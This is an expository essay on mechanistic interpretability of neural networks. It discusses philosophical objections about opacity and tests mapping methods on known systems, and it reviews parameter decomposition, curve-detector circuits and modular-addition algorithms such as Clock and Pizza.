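A classifier that sorts film reviews illustrates how size can make an algorithm hard to understand. If a short review contains four positive words and two negative ones, a person can explain the verdict by saying that the positive words outweigh the negative ones. As reviews get longer, there are eventually too many relevant words for anyone to keep in mind, even though each word has its own simple probability. Instrumentality does much less harm by itself. Søgaard compares a hidden neuron that combines several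 inputs to the concept of mass, which is volume multiplied by density and is easy to understand in the formula for momentum.

Søgaard found no examples in the literature of small models with inference-opacity, and suggests as a "bold empirical hypothesis" that there are none. He does not claim to have proved that size is the only cause. He classes both of his kinds of opacity as functional, in Creel's sense, and sets structural opacity aside. His view therefore supports Creel's conclusion that large networks lack functional transparency, but it does not directly address whether a component map could provide structural transparency.

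The verdict on size faces a difficulty, because a very large tree can have a short description. A decision tree that checks whether an odd number of 20 switches are on needs 2^20 end points, or just over a million. An expert might study it for weeks without seeing the pattern. But once someone notices that the tree checks for an odd number, one sentence explains every output, even though the tree is no smaller. Its size made the description hard to find, but would have kept the tree opaque only if nobody had found one. This suggests that the objection about shorter descriptions matters more than the objection about the number of units.

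The remedy that Søgaard proposes points the same way, since he compares explaining a network to summarising a book. A one-page summary of *The Lord of the Rings* has to leave things out, and a half-page summary has to leave out more. For a network, the aim is to find the summary that minimises a weighted sum of two costs:

mismatch with the network + λ × size of the summary

Raising λ favours shorter summaries at the expense of accuracy. Researchers can already remove 95% of the parameters from some networks with little loss of performance. That would still leave 50,000 parameters in a network of a million, or almost 9 billion of the 175 billion in GPT-3, a language model from 2020. A smaller network with similar performance might also use a different algorithm, as the two exclusive-or networks do. Its summary could then be short and accurate about outputs but wrong about how the original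 works.

### Replies that change the units

Rabiza quotes Creel's remark about tiny, simple and numerous units, and replies that single neurons are the wrong units to map. *Deep Neural Networks and Scientific Representation* (2026) describes the worry that neurons tend to be polysemantic and that some parts of a network, such as individual weights, may have no meaning at all, which is one reason to agree with Rabiza. Some researchers disputed this view of neurons in 2026. Even if a weight has no meaning of its own, that need not be an obstacle, since the individual gates in an adder do not stand for anything in arithmetic until someone groups them into stages.

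Rabiza proposes circuits and patterns of activation as better units. His examples are a study of curve detectors in an image-recognition network and a study that used dictionary learning to extract features from a small language model. The curve detectors fit the reply well, because researchers could describe a circuit of about 50,000 parameters in a few sentences. The language-model study fits it less well, because researchers replaced a layer of 512 neurons with more than 4,000 features, about eight times as many units, although people found the features much easier to interpret. Changing the units can therefore answer one of Creel's charges while making another worse.

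In *Explaining AI through Mechanistic Interpretability*, the philosophers Lena Kästner and Barnaby Crook argue that researchers should study complex AI systems as biologists study organisms. Biologists break a function into smaller functions, look for the part that performs each one, and sometimes rebuild the mechanism to check their account. Kästner and Crook want researchers to study whole networks this way because explanations of single decisions do not show how a system will behave in new situations.

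Kästner and Crook illustrate this with CLIP, a model that learned to match images from the internet with their accompanying text. CLIP could classify an apple as a phone if someone stuck a paper label reading "phone" on it. They say that ordinary reliability testing would not have led anyone to expect this mistake, and that identifying the label as the important part of the image does not explain it. Researchers found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which makes the mistake easy to explain and predict. The example also weighs somewhat against Creel's objection, because the useful units were single neurons. But it covers only one kind of mistake, and a person could understand it while knowing very little about the rest of CLIP.

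On the charge about numbers, Kästner and Crook reply that nobody needs to examine GPT-3's 175 billion parameters one at a time. A pattern can involve many parameters and recur in many places, like the repeated stage in the adder, and software may be able to do some of the searching. They add that an explanation can be useful without going down to the parameters. Their main argument, however, calls for explanations that capture a network's entire functional structure, while much of their defence is that partial explanations are still worth having. Both claims may be true, but evidence that partial explanations are useful does not show that complete ones are achievable.

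Kästner and Crook also consider the worry that a network may not divide into parts with separate functions. They think this is a matter of degree, and that only serious attempts to find such parts will settle the question for a particular network. They are more hopeful about networks than about brains, which nobody fully understands after decades of work. Researchers know every weight in a network, can carry out any experiment on it with complete precision, and can design networks to be easier to study. These advantages help researchers find a description but do not guarantee that a short one exists. If researchers lack the concepts to describe what a network does, Kästner and Crook expect them to invent new ones, as scientists have often done.

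Rabiza is more cautious about how far the approach will go. Some features may be too subtle or abstract for people to recognise, and explanations of small systems may not carry over to large ones. The language model in the dictionary-learning study had a single layer, while GPT-3 has 96. A reader can list every combination of the two inputs to an AND or OR perceptron, but 300 such inputs have more combinations than there are atoms in the observable universe. A large network may also resemble what philosophers call a non-decomposable system, in which the behaviour of each part depends heavily on many others.

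The philosopher Daniel Kostić goes further. According to Rabiza, he thinks these networks are so complex that complete knowledge of their components, activities and organisation is practically unattainable from the start. Kostić has written about an alternative, topological explanation, which uses the overall pattern of connections in a system rather than the job of each part. Such an explanation might show, for example, that a network keeps working after random damage because there are many routes between its neurons. That would be worth knowing, but it would not show which algorithm the network follows or how its parts carry it out.

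Kostić's doubt is reasonable if a mechanistic explanation must account for every relevant part, without gaps or placeholders, as some philosophers require. Rabiza defends a weaker standard that allows "mechanism sketches", which deliberately omit some details. A sketch of an adder can leave out the voltages in its wires without making the addition any harder to understand. Leaving out parts of a trained network because nobody knows what they do is much riskier, since those parts might matter. Whether an incomplete map is good enough therefore depends on what is missing and on whether its makers know how much that affects the network's behaviour.

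### Five requirements for a map

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that people should judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. A biologist can study an organ, a cell or a molecule, and none of these levels is the only mechanistic one. This standard is a sensible way to approach Creel's objection because it allows maps with units other than neurons but still requires them to be useful for these purposes. A map that met five requirements would answer the charges that apply to maps.

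1. Describable units. A person can say what makes each unit active and what its activity does in the rest of the network. Williams and colleagues point out that researchers use "feature" both for something inside a network and for the property of the input that it represents. A good description covers both. If researchers know only that a neuron responds to pictures of curves, they do not yet know what the network uses it for.

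2. A manageable number of units. A person can learn and use the map in a reasonable time. There is no fixed limit, and repetition helps, since someone who understands one stage of the adder does not have to learn the other 31. Units can also form larger groups, provided that the groups have descriptions of their own.

3. Interactions included. The map shows how units affect one another, in enough detail for a reader to work out what would happen if someone switched off one unit or several together. This answers the charge about contributions. A list of labelled neurons without their connections would not, because it could not distinguish the AND perceptron from the OR perceptron.

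4. High coverage. The map accounts for most of the network's behaviour or computation, and its makers say how much is left over. A complete account may be unattainable, as Kostić thinks, so this requirement allows some gaps. But a perfect explanation of 2% of a network would leave Creel's objection to the other 98% untouched.

5. Correct predictions on new inputs. A reader can use the map to predict what the network will do with inputs that its makers did not use to draw it up. Someone who confused the two exclusive-or networks would be right about all four binary inputs but wrong about (0.5, 0.5). The predictions should cover internal activations and the effects of ablation as well as outputs, because a wrong account of the algorithm can still give the right output.

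The complete list of weights that Creel considers includes every interaction and covers the whole network. It also gives correct predictions, given enough time to do the arithmetic. It fails the requirements that the units be describable and manageable in number. Researchers could meet those two requirements by keeping only the parts they can describe, but they would then lose coverage. Søgaard's comparison with book summaries involves the same trade-off. Because of this trade-off, meeting one or two requirements is weak evidence about the rest.

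A map that met all five requirements would also supply the missing algorithm, because its units and their interactions would together describe a procedure. If there were few enough of them, a person could follow the procedure and check it against the network. None of these requirements has a natural threshold. For example, an engineer who wants to fix one kind of mistake can accept much lower coverage than a regulator who wants to rule out dangerous behaviour.

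## Tests on systems whose workings are already known

It is hard to tell whether a map of a trained network is right, because there is no known correct answer to check it against. Researchers can therefore test a mapping method on a system that people already understand. For instance, someone could give a colleague the weights of the counting network for exclusive-or, without saying what they do, and see whether the colleague's method finds the count.

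How much such a test proves depends partly on how the system's workings are known. The engineers who designed a microprocessor know what its parts are for, and so does someone who has translated a program into a network's weights. For a small trained network, the "known" workings are sometimes only what researchers expect training to have produced.

### A microprocessor running Donkey Kong

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied standard methods for analysing brain data to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Another team had already removed the chip's casing, photographed the silicon and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect. A simulation based on these connections can run Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall while recording the state of every transistor. Jonas and Kording simulated ten seconds of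 each game without a player.

Electrical engineers understand this chip at every level. It repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, often by changing its registers, which hold one byte each. To add two registers, it uses an arithmetic unit made of one-bit adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether the methods would lead to a description like this one.

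In the ablation study, they forced each transistor in turn to stay on, and checked whether each game still drew its first frame.

| Effect of ablating a transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| No game fails | 1,565 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| All three games fail | 1,560 |

The published transistor counts add up to 3,511, one too many. Each transistor does a small part of a simple job, such as adding, and a game fails without that transistor if it needs the job done before the first frame. It would therefore be misleading to call some of the 186 "Donkey Kong transistors", as a neuroscientist might. The finding would probably not carry over to a fourth game.

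Correlations were no more helpful. The switching rates of a few transistors depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel displayed, although Jonas and Kording knew that the five they showed as examples had no direct role in setting that brightness. A model that treated 64 transistors as independent failed badly at predicting how many would switch together, even though most pairs were almost uncorrelated.

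Jonas and Kording also tested whether past activity in one region of the chip helped predict activity in another. The test correctly indicated that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic, but in Pitfall it did not detect the accumulator's effect on the registers. When they summarised the activity of all the transistors as six underlying signals, some of the six matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches the chip between reading and writing memory. Both are real and important, but someone who discovered them would still know very little about how the chip processes information.

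The complete wiring diagram was enough to simulate the chip perfectly. An algorithm could also use it to sort transistors into groups with similar connections, such as the transistors that store information from one clock tick to the next. But the diagram does not show which transistors form an adder, or what the adder is for. Like a complete list of a network's weights, the diagram has too many units and does not describe them.

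The methods failed to find a shorter description of the chip, although one exists and computer science students learn it. The result therefore does not support the further worry that a network may have no shorter description.

The comparison with neural networks also has limits. Jonas and Kording ran whole games, and they say they would have learned more from ablations if they had controlled exactly which code the chip was executing. They could also have searched for adders if they had known that processors contain them. People who study neural networks can choose every input and often start with a guess about what they will find.

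The chip is also the wrong part of a computer to compare with a network's weights. In Olah's comparison between networks and software, the chip corresponds to the architecture and the game cartridge to the weights. The rules of Donkey Kong are in the program on the cartridge, and the chip will run any compatible cartridge, so no analysis of the chip's wiring diagram alone could have found those rules. Researchers who study a network's weights are at least studying the part that corresponds to the program.

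The study casts doubt on naming a neuron after the inputs that activate it or after the task that fails without it, both of which are common in research on networks. Researchers who used either method on the transistors would have confidently mislabeled them.

### Programs compiled into weights

Researchers can build a transformer that runs a chosen program. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Attention layers move information between tokens. MLP layers, which are ordinary layers of neurons, process each token separately. Both kinds of layer add their results to the residual stream, where later layers can use them.

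Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, describe a compiler that turns programs into transformer weights. The programs are in RASP, a small language whose operations resemble those of a transformer. One of them, frac_prevs, works out what fraction of the letters so far are "x". It has two steps:

is_x = 1 if the token is "x", otherwise 0
frac_prevs = the average of is_x over this token and all earlier ones

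For the string "xacx", the values are:

| Token | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is_x | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| frac_prevs | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The compiler first builds a graph of the program's operations and works out which values each one can produce. It then translates each operation into a block of weights, using neurons for steps that involve a single token and attention for steps that combine several. Finally, it assigns the blocks to layers and fills in the weight matrices. Each variable gets a part of the residual stream that nothing else uses.

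For frac_prevs, the residual stream has 14 numbers per token. Twelve hold the input, including a constant 1, and the other two hold is_x and frac_prevs. The first attention layer does nothing. The first MLP layer computes is_x for each token. The second attention layer gives equal weight to the current token and every earlier one, so it averages is_x and writes the result as frac_prevs. The last MLP layer does nothing. The two idle layers are there only because the architecture must alternate between attention and MLP layers, starting with attention.

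Anyone with the compiler's records therefore knows the algorithm and where it is in the model. If someone used an interpretability method and concluded that the second attention layer detects the letter "x", we would know for certain that the conclusion was wrong.

A correct answer would be less impressive, because a network with a separate labelled place for every variable is unusually easy to read. Lindner and colleagues concede that their compiled models may not be realistic, though training could in principle produce such weights. They made some of the models harder to read by training a compression step that squeezed the residual stream into fewer numbers. They kept the compiled weights fixed and penalised changes to the computation. The compressed models dropped unneeded features and stored less important ones in overlapping form, as many researchers think ordinary networks do.

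*InterpBench* (2024) trains new networks to follow known circuits. It has 85 transformers based on compiled programs, plus one based on a circuit that other researchers had proposed for the language model GPT-2. That circuit handles sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". The InterpBench network trained to follow it has six layers, each with four attention heads (units that work side by side in an attention layer).

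Since the builders know which heads and MLP layers belong to each circuit, they can score any method for finding circuits. Suppose that 8 of a network's 30 components belong to the circuit, and a method picks 10 components, including 6 of the 8. It has found 75% of the circuit, and 60% of its picks are right. Both figures matter, because a method that picked all 30 components would find the whole circuit without distinguishing it from the rest of the network.

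A perfect score would show only that a method can find the right components, not that it can determine what they do. In the GPT-2 case, it would show that the method can find the proposed circuit in a network trained to contain it, but not whether GPT-2 itself uses that circuit.

### Splitting the weights into parts

Parameter decomposition tries to find a network's parts by analyzing its weights, whereas most methods, including sparse autoencoders, analyze its activations. If the weights are a network's code, parameter decomposition is the more direct route to structural transparency. Goodfire, the interpretability company that developed the latest version of the method, calls the contents of the weights "neural code".

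Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, set out three aims for splitting up a network's weights:

- The parts add up to the original weights.
- On any one input, the network needs as few of the parts as possible.
- Each part is as simple as possible.

A network might use many neurons in several layers to store the fact that the sky is blue. If a single part stores that fact, removing that part should not change the network's output on inputs unrelated to the sky.

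They tried the method on a very small network that squeezes five inputs into two numbers and then reconstructs them:

output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The matrix W has two rows and five columns, with one column for each input. The columns can point to the corners of a regular pentagon. Each input then also causes a small response in the outputs for its neighbours, but the bias and the ReLU remove this response as long as few inputs are on at once. When an input is zero, its column of W has no effect, so the natural parts of W are five matrices, each keeping a different column of W and setting the rest to zero.

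In a model with five inputs, Braun and colleagues' attribution-based method found five parts that pointed in almost exactly the right directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.998 (1 would be perfect), but were about 11% too small. This case was very brittle, and the method worked only after a special adjustment. In a version with 40 inputs and ten hidden numbers, the similarity was 0.996 and the parts were 6.5% too small.

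This test is partly circular. Braun and colleagues treat the five columns as the right answer largely because they add up to W, few of them matter at once, and each one is simple. Those are also the method's three aims. The result shows that the method can find the parts that best meet its aims, but it is much weaker evidence that those parts are the real parts of a network. Here the arithmetic gives some independent support for the five columns, since a column multiplied by zero has no effect. In a larger network it is rarely so obvious which weights have no effect.

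The attribution-based method also needed a lot of memory, because each part took up as much as the whole network, and users had to guess in advance how many parts would be active. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) replaced these large parts with pieces that each belong to one weight matrix. Each piece responds to one pattern in its input and writes one pattern to its output.

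A helper network gives each piece an importance score g between 0 and 1 for each input. During training, the method multiplies the piece by a random number between g and 1. A piece with a score of 1 is therefore unchanged, while one with a score of 0 can take any strength from zero to full. Training penalises both high scores and changes in the original network's output, so a piece should get a high score only when the output depends on it.

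This version recovered the columns of both small networks almost perfectly, with a similarity of 1.000 and sizes within about 1% of the true values. It also succeeded on a network with an extra matrix in the middle that passes its input on unchanged, where the attribution-based method had failed.

The two methods disagreed about another network, which has 50 neurons and learned to approximate 100 functions of the form x + ReLU(x), one for each input. Both split the weights leading into the neurons into 100 parts. For the weights leading out, the attribution-based method found roughly one part per function, while the stochastic method found a single block of 50 pieces that always act together. Bushnaq and colleagues think the earlier, attribution-based result was wrong because of a badly chosen setting, and say they were originally unsure which result to expect. They were therefore using the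 stochastic method to help decide what the correct answer was, even though this network was supposed to test that method.

*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* raises a more basic doubt about the same network. It examines why the network performs better than one that computes only 50 of the functions. The improvement seems to come from an unintended mixing of inputs in the training task, and it disappears when researchers remove the mixing. This shows that people can misjudge what even a network with 50 neurons has learned, though it does not prove that either decomposition is wrong.

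### A language model with no answer key

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied a further version of the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They split up all 24 weight matrices in its layers, but not the tables that convert between tokens and numbers, which hold more than half of the parameters. The result was about 10,000 pieces that are in use, of which an average of 205 matter for any one token.

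This version adds a search for the most damaging combinations of ablations. If two pieces push the output equally hard in opposite directions, removing both changes nothing, so a test that always removed them together would wrongly count both as unimportant. A more extreme failure would be a decomposition that gave every training example its own piece, which could reproduce every output without showing how the network works. To rule this out, the output must be preserved when any combination of supposedly unimportant pieces is ablated.

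Nobody knows the model's true parts, so the researchers had to judge the decomposition indirectly. For example, they measured how well the model predicts text when it runs on the pieces.

| What the model runs on | Prediction error | Training compute at which the original had this error |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| All the pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important pieces, with the others at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
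| Only pieces with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |

Together, the pieces closely match the original weights. But the few that supposedly matter for each token predict text only about as well as the original model did after 12% of its training compute had been used. This is a substantial gap for a map meant to have high coverage.

A bigger problem is that some sets of "unimportant" pieces matter a great deal in combination, as the search for damaging ablations showed. The difference between the ablated and original models' predictions, where 0 means identical, was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching and 40 after 320. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness may be an unreasonable requirement, because an intensive search can exploit random noise in otherwise idle parts of the network. They do not know how much robustness is enough, but suspect that a better decomposition would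 be much more robust.

After "< u , v", the model gives the closing bracket ">" a probability of 0.547. Using a lenient test of importance, the researchers could explain this prediction with 14 pieces. Ablating two of them cut the probability to 0.046, so the explanation had identified pieces that mattered. But the 14-piece explanation failed completely under the damaging ablations. When the researchers applied the strict test to a similar prediction, after "< u", they needed 162 pieces. Even then, their diagram showed how strongly the pieces influence one another but not the calculation that connects them, so the diagram alone was not enough to work out the model's output.

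Most encouragingly, the number of pieces in use hardly depends on how many the method is allowed. It stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 when the researchers varied the limit from half to four times its usual value. This suggests the count reflects something about the model and not just the settings, although a different set of pieces might do equally well.

The method's earlier successes on small networks were a good reason to try it on the language model, but they are weak evidence that these pieces are the right ones. In the five-input network, a column is either in use or multiplied by zero. But Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that pieces of the language model affect its output to varying degrees, while the importance scores mostly sort them into two groups. Failure on a built system would be more informative, at least if the system resembled a trained network in the ways the method relies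 on, because a method that can't find cleanly separated parts is unlikely to find less separated ones.

In a May 2026 post, narrated by LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026), the developers called parameter decomposition "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". The 67-million-parameter model in their paper is about 1/2,600 the size of GPT-3, and they describe it there as still small and leave larger models to future work.

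## Circuits read from trained weights

Parameter decomposition automatically splits all of a network's weights into pieces, and people then work out what the pieces do. Circuit analysis, an older method, starts from one behavior of a network and traces the weights responsible for it, mostly by hand.

### Three claims about neural networks

The first general statement of the method appeared in 2020, the same year as Creel's paper. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, studied InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories, and made three claims about neural networks in general:

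1. Features are the basic units of a network. A feature is a direction in a layer's activations, often just a single neuron, and people can understand what it responds to.
2. Weights connect features into circuits, which people can also understand.
3. Similar features and circuits form in different networks. Researchers call this the universality hypothesis.

"Zoom In" calls its three claims speculative and compares them with three claims about cells that Theodor Schwann made in 1839, the last of which turned out to be badly wrong. If the first two claims are right, Creel was too pessimistic about maps of small units, because a person could make sense of individual neurons and the weights between them. If the third is wrong, and every network has its own features and circuits, researchers would have to start again with each new model.

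*Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines a circuit as a subgraph of a network, made up of neurons and the weighted connections between them, that carries out one coherent computation. To find one, a researcher chooses a behaviour and looks for the units that take part in it, for example by checking which inputs activate them. The researcher then reads the weights between these units, writes down an algorithm that the weights could carry out, and tests it by ablating or editing parts of the network or by building a replacement from the description. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) describes the process as a cycle, because a failed test sends the researcher back to choose different units or a different algorithm.

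### Curve detectors, traced and rebuilt

One layer of InceptionV1 contains a family of ten neurons that respond to curved lines with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each responds most strongly to a different orientation, and together they cover the full circle. The article *Curve Detectors* recommends curves as a test case partly because artificial curves are easy to generate. Curves are also only slightly more complicated than edges, which most researchers already agreed networks detect.

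Olah and colleagues first collected evidence about what activates the neurons. When they adjusted an image to activate a neuron as strongly as possible, the image filled with curves. The photographs that activated it most contained curves at the expected angle. Drawn curves also activated it, but straight lines and sharp corners did not activate it strongly. When they gradually rotated a photograph, one neuron's activation faded as the next neuron's rose.

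All this supports the label "curve detector" but doesn't explain how the neurons detect curves. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) traced the connections between neurons to find out. The network's first layer responds to edges. Later layers combine edges into lines and simple curves, and the ten neurons combine these into larger curves.

The last step is the easiest to see in the weights. InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so it applies the same small grid of weights at every position in an image. The weights from one early curve detector to one of the ten later neurons form a five-by-five grid. If both neurons detect curves at the same angle, the large positive weights lie along a curve, with small or negative weights around them. The later neuron therefore responds most when the early detector detects short pieces of curve all along that path. Early detectors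 for the opposite angle have negative weights to the later neuron, so they reduce its activation.

The pattern of weights rotates with the neuron's preferred angle, so one description covers the whole family, much as one description covers all 32 stages of the adder. This is why Rabiza could use the circuit as an example of something with many parameters but a short description.

Cammarata and colleagues then built their own curve detectors. They wrote a small program that set the weights of hundreds of neurons in five layers of a blank network, following their description and using no training. They showed artificial curves to both networks and found that the hand-built neurons' activations approximated those of the originals across a range of radii and angles. But the hand-built detectors handle colours and textures poorly, and the original neurons have many smaller weights whose purpose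 nobody had worked out.

Rebuilding is stronger evidence than labelling because it leaves less room for vagueness. A person can correctly call a neuron a curve detector without knowing what any of its weights do, and nobody could build a working processor from labels such as "Donkey Kong transistor". Building a curve detector requires choosing a value for every weight, and a serious mistake will produce the wrong activations.

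A successful copy might still work differently from the original, as Olah (2025) points out about artificial replacements for parts of a network in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*. The risk is smaller for the curve detectors because the researchers set the weights by hand to follow a pattern they had seen in the original weights at each stage. A copy designed only to match the final activations would be much weaker evidence.

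Circuits deeper in InceptionV1 are harder to rebuild, though some are still readable. The network has separate chains of neurons for left-facing and right-facing dog heads. The two chains inhibit each other, and later neurons respond to heads facing either way. When researchers removed a detector for right-facing heads and necks, the network misclassified right-facing animals, as expected if the circuit works this way.

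Other neurons are harder to read this way. One responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Another detects cars from wheels at the bottom and windows at the top, but in the next layer the network spreads this information over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, a single weight covers 25 possible relationships. A reader can't tell from the weight which of them matter.

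### Addition on a clock face

Modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a 12-hour clock (10 + 3 = 1), is a popular test for circuit analysis because the task is exact and small. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers that wrap around at 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The model soon memorised these pairs but learned to add the others correctly only much later, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking.

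According to Nanda and colleagues, the network places each number on a circle and adds angles. A number a has the coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w is the angle between one number and the next. The network then combines the coordinates of a and b using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)
sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

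Finally, it gives every possible answer c a score:

score(c) = cos(w(a + b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))·sin(wc) = cos(w(a + b − c))

The score is highest when c is the correct answer, because the angle in the last expression is then zero or a whole number of turns.

On an ordinary clock, each hour is 30 degrees. To add 10 and 3, we start with their positions: 10 is at 300 degrees, with coordinates (0.5, −0.87), and 3 is at 90 degrees, with coordinates (0, 1). The first identity gives 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87, and the second gives −0.87 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The point (0.87, 0.5) is at 30 degrees, or one o'clock. The score is 1 for the answer 1, 0.87 for the neighbouring answers 12 and 2, and −1 for the answer 7, on the opposite side.

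A single circle separates the 113 possible answers poorly. The trained network uses five circles, each with 113 positions. Adding 1 to a number moves it 14 positions around the first circle and 35, 41, 42 and 52 positions around the others. On the first circle, an answer that is too large by 8 scores 0.998, almost as much as the correct answer's 1, because 8 steps of 14 positions come to 112, one short of a full turn. But the same wrong answer scores badly on some of the other circles. If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 in total and the wrong one about 1.4.

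Nanda and colleagues tested their account by replacing or removing parts of the network and measuring its prediction error:

| Change to the network | Prediction error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace 433 of the 512 neurons with formulas that each use one circle | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the parts of the output that belong to the five circles | 0.00000007 |
| Keep only the ten directions in the neurons' activations that carry the sines and cosines | 0.00000012 |
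| Remove those ten directions and keep everything else | 5.27 |

An error of 5.27 is worse than random guessing. The removals show that the network depends on the ten directions, and the replacements show that it needs little else. The network even predicts better without the rest, presumably because the rest is left over from memorising. But a description that predicts better than the network does not match it perfectly.

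The researchers also used the description to study training. They tracked how well the network did with only the five circles and how badly it did without them, and found that the circuit mostly formed between steps 1,400 and 9,400. Accuracy on new pairs rose sharply only afterwards, as the network shed what it had memorised. Someone watching only the accuracy would have thought the network learned the method suddenly.

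Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Modular addition without black-boxes* that this account describes what goes into the layer of neurons and what comes out, but not how the neurons turn one into the other. In Creel's terms, the account would provide good functional transparency but leave a gap in structural transparency.

### Clocks and pizzas

The gap mattered because a network can compute the same answers from the same circles in more than one way. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar transformers to add numbers modulo 59. They concluded that ordinary transformers multiply coordinates as above, which they called the Clock algorithm. When they fixed attention so that every token always had the same weight, the networks seemed to use another method, which they called the Pizza algorithm.

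The Pizza algorithm averages the two points. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 10 and 3 is (0.25, 0.07), at an angle of 15 degrees. Doubling this angle gives 30 degrees, or one o'clock. For 6 + 7, the midpoint is at 195 degrees, which doubles to 390 degrees, also one o'clock. The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre, so each answer corresponds to two opposite parts of the circle, like slices of a pizza.

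The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the clock. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. In general, the Pizza score is the Clock score multiplied by |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, which shrinks to zero as the two inputs approach opposite points. With 59 positions, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some come close. Networks compensate by using several circles, since numbers that are far apart on one may be close together on another. In a fixed-attention network, Zhong and colleagues found that one circle alone gave the right answer 33% of the time, three circles 91%, and the complete network 100%.

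When individual circles in this network were isolated, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in its scores, and the Clock formula for about 75%. A researcher who had considered only the Clock might have accepted 75% as a reasonable match, so tests of a proposed algorithm are more convincing when they include a rival.

The two algorithms also do not cover most of the networks that Zhong and colleagues trained. Only about 34% of their one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles, and 6% of their four-layer transformers did. Zhong and colleagues left a detailed analysis of the others for future work.

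Yip and colleagues later explained the layer of neurons in Pizza networks. The network doubles the angle by approximating an integral, the area under a curve. Each neuron contributes roughly one narrow rectangle of that area, and the rectangles add up to nearly the exact value. This explanation let the researchers prove limits on the layer's error without running it on every possible pair. They found the same structure in another 150 transformers. Their work comes close to what Creel asks for, because it explains how hundreds of neurons produce the result together.

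Two later papers question whether Clock and Pizza are different algorithms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that Clock and Pizza networks both carry out an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem combines partial information about a number. For example, if a positive whole number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Similarly, each group of neurons in the networks narrows the answer to a set of possibilities, and the correct answer is where the sets overlap.

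Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, make the stronger claim that the Clock algorithm is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice". They compared 703 trained networks and examined a supposed Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both the supposed Clock networks and the Pizza networks, the inputs to the neurons formed a filled disc, as they would if the network had added the two points, rather than the thin circle that the Clock algorithm would produce.

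The tests by Nanda and colleagues do not rule this out, because most of them examined the neurons' activations and the final scores, and a network could produce similar results by multiplying coordinates or by averaging points. Their account still looks right about the circles and the scoring, but the multiplication step is in serious doubt. The account was one of the most complete of any trained network, and it passed every ablation test they tried.

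How much was wrong depends partly on what counts as the same algorithm. In Zhong and colleagues' two main examples, the distance between the inputs affected the scores much more in the fixed-attention network than in the ordinary one. That might mean the networks use two algorithms, or that they follow one algorithm in slightly different ways. Either way, a person who wanted to change how a network handles distant numbers would need to know about the difference.

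Other evidence suggests that the circles are common. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports periodic features and the same trigonometric identities in an image-generating network that learned to add numbers shown as pictures.

*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that networks that multiply numbers with wrap-around are readable once the numbers are put in the right order around the circle. Earlier studies used the wrong order and found a dense mixture of every frequency, which made multiplication seem to be an exception by suggesting a less readable algorithm. Suppose the numbers wrap around at 7. The powers of 3, starting with 3 to the power of 0, are then 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. To multiply 6 by 4, one can add their positions in this list, which are 3 and 4 when counting from 0, to get 7. The list repeats after six entries,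 so position 7 is the same as position 1, which holds 3, the remainder when 6 × 4 = 24 is divided by 7. With the numbers in this order, the same network has few frequencies and its neurons fall into clear groups.

### Networks trained to have few connections

If tangled weights make circuits hard to find, training networks with fewer nonzero weights may help. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this with language models trained on Python code in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections.

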